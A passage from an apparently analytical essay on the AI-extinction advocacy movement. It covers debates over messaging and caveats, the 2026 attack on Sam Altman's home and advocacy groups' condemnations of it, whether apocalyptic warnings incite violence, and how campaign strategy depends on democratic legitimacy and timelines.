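Part of this dispute is about how likely extinction is, not about tone. Yudkowsky and Soares believe the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so they can honestly repeat it without caveats. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% would be saying something she thinks is probably false. She could still say bluntly that nobody should accept a 10% chance of killing everyone. Colleagues who want her to go further would have to persuade her that the risk is higher.

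The claim that caveats reduced the book's audience is easier to test. Researchers could show some people the book's main claim alone and others the same claim followed by a sympathetic expert's reservations. A month later, they could ask both groups whether they remembered the claim, were worried or had contacted a politician. A fall in coverage after the launch would be weak evidence that caveats were to blame, because interest in most books fades then anyway.

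### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the 20-year-old suspect then went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Officers allegedly found kerosene, a lighter and a document that called for killing the heads of AI companies. He faces federal charges and a state charge of attempted murder, and has pleaded not guilty. In July, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court* (2026) reported that his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis.

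The groups quickly condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" the same day in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI condemned all violence and intimidation in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). It said the suspect had posted 34 messages on its public chat server over about two years, and that moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one. He had never held a role in PauseAI or attended its events.

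Stop AI, a smaller group that protests at AI companies' offices, also condemned the violence. It said the suspect had once asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. Stop AI's two founders had come from PauseAI. Holly Elmore told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that she had expelled them because they wanted to break the law through civil disobedience. In November 2025, callers told police that one of the founders had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices. *You can't trust violence* reports that its writer, who also fears extinction from AI, telephoned AI companies to warn them about him. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025.

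### Whether stark warnings lead to violence

The document officers found referred to humanity's "impending extinction", so some blamed the people who warn of extinction. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers" should look at what they had "helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised these groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. Abrams also asked for milder language in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026).

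Mauro Lubrano, who has written a book on anti-technology extremism, warned against confusing campaigners for regulation with violent extremists. He thinks ignoring people's fears about technology can make them resentful. PauseAI similarly argues that peaceful organisations give frightened people something lawful to do, and that some of these people would act alone without them.

Yudkowsky argues that, moral objections aside, violence couldn't prevent extinction. Other people would replace any executive or researcher who was stopped, and other companies would buy the chips. He thinks only a law that applied everywhere could work, and that violence loses the public support such a law would need. He has proposed that governments be willing to enforce a treaty by bombing a data centre that defied it. He distinguishes this from street violence because a state's rules are public and people can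 avoid the force by obeying them.

One critic listed in The AI Daily Brief objected that thinking violence is ineffective is different from not wanting it. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Zvi Mowshowitz answered this kind of complaint by saying that nearly everyone already agrees violence is immoral, so people explain the less obvious point, that it won't work.

A single attack by someone who may have been severely ill can't show what effect stark warnings generally have. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) found no clear trend of AI-related violence. The Bridging Divides Initiative at Princeton had counted at least six cases in a year of local officials being threatened or harassed over AI policy or data centres. Days before the attack in San Francisco, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported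 a data centre. He found a note reading "No data centers", though police had not given a motive. Campaigners wouldn't necessarily make violence less likely by talking about local grievances instead of extinction.

Weiss-Blatt and PauseAI could both be right, because warnings could push a few people towards violence while organised groups steer others away from it. To learn how much warnings contribute to violence, researchers would need to compare many attackers with the far larger number of people who heard the same warnings and hurt nobody. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risks, thinks it is wrong to blame AI safety groups for the attack, but he also thinks they should work continuously to prevent radicalisation. They can do that without waiting for that research.

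Altman also asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* pointed out that he and other company heads had spent a decade describing AI in existential terms. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. A rule against frightening language would therefore apply to AI companies as well as protesters.

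Yudkowsky argues that people shouldn't reject a belief because someone might use it to justify violence, since that has no bearing on whether the belief is true. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the attack as evidence against the risk, but it doesn't answer people who accept that he may be right and ask him to choose his words differently.

### Differences over democracy and time

Even if campaigners agreed on which messages work and how legislators react to them, they might still disagree about who should decide AI policy. Leicht (2026), in *Seductive Salience*, recommends keeping policies that need careful design, probably including rules for the most advanced models, away from public attention for a while. He admits that this delays the public's say and that it troubles him, but he argues that elected representatives should get a chance to work out a solution, which voters can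 then judge. McCoy calls this outlook "anti-politics". An experiment could show that quiet negotiation produces better-drafted laws, but not whether better drafting justifies leaving people out of a decision about their own jobs or survival.

The choice also depends on how long campaigners think they have. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI's British branch, finds hope in the campaign against slavery, but that campaign took 20 years to win its first Act. *The current AI strategic landscape* describes campaigns against the combined power of governments and corporations as slow going at best, and says there probably isn't time for one. Its writer has spent a lifetime on such campaigns.

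The choice between a narrow campaign and a broad coalition can depend on when someone expects superintelligence to arrive. Suppose, as an invented example, that a narrow campaign has a 10% chance of winning a ban within three years and no chance after that, while a broad coalition has a 40% chance but needs ten years. Someone who is 85% sure that superintelligence will arrive after the third year but before the tenth gives the coalition only a 6% chance of winning in time (40% of the remaining 15%), so she should choose the narrow campaign. A colleague who puts the chance of arrival in that period at 40% gives the coalition a 24% chance and should choose it instead. With these figures, the narrow campaign is the better choice only if the chance of arrival in that period is above 75%.
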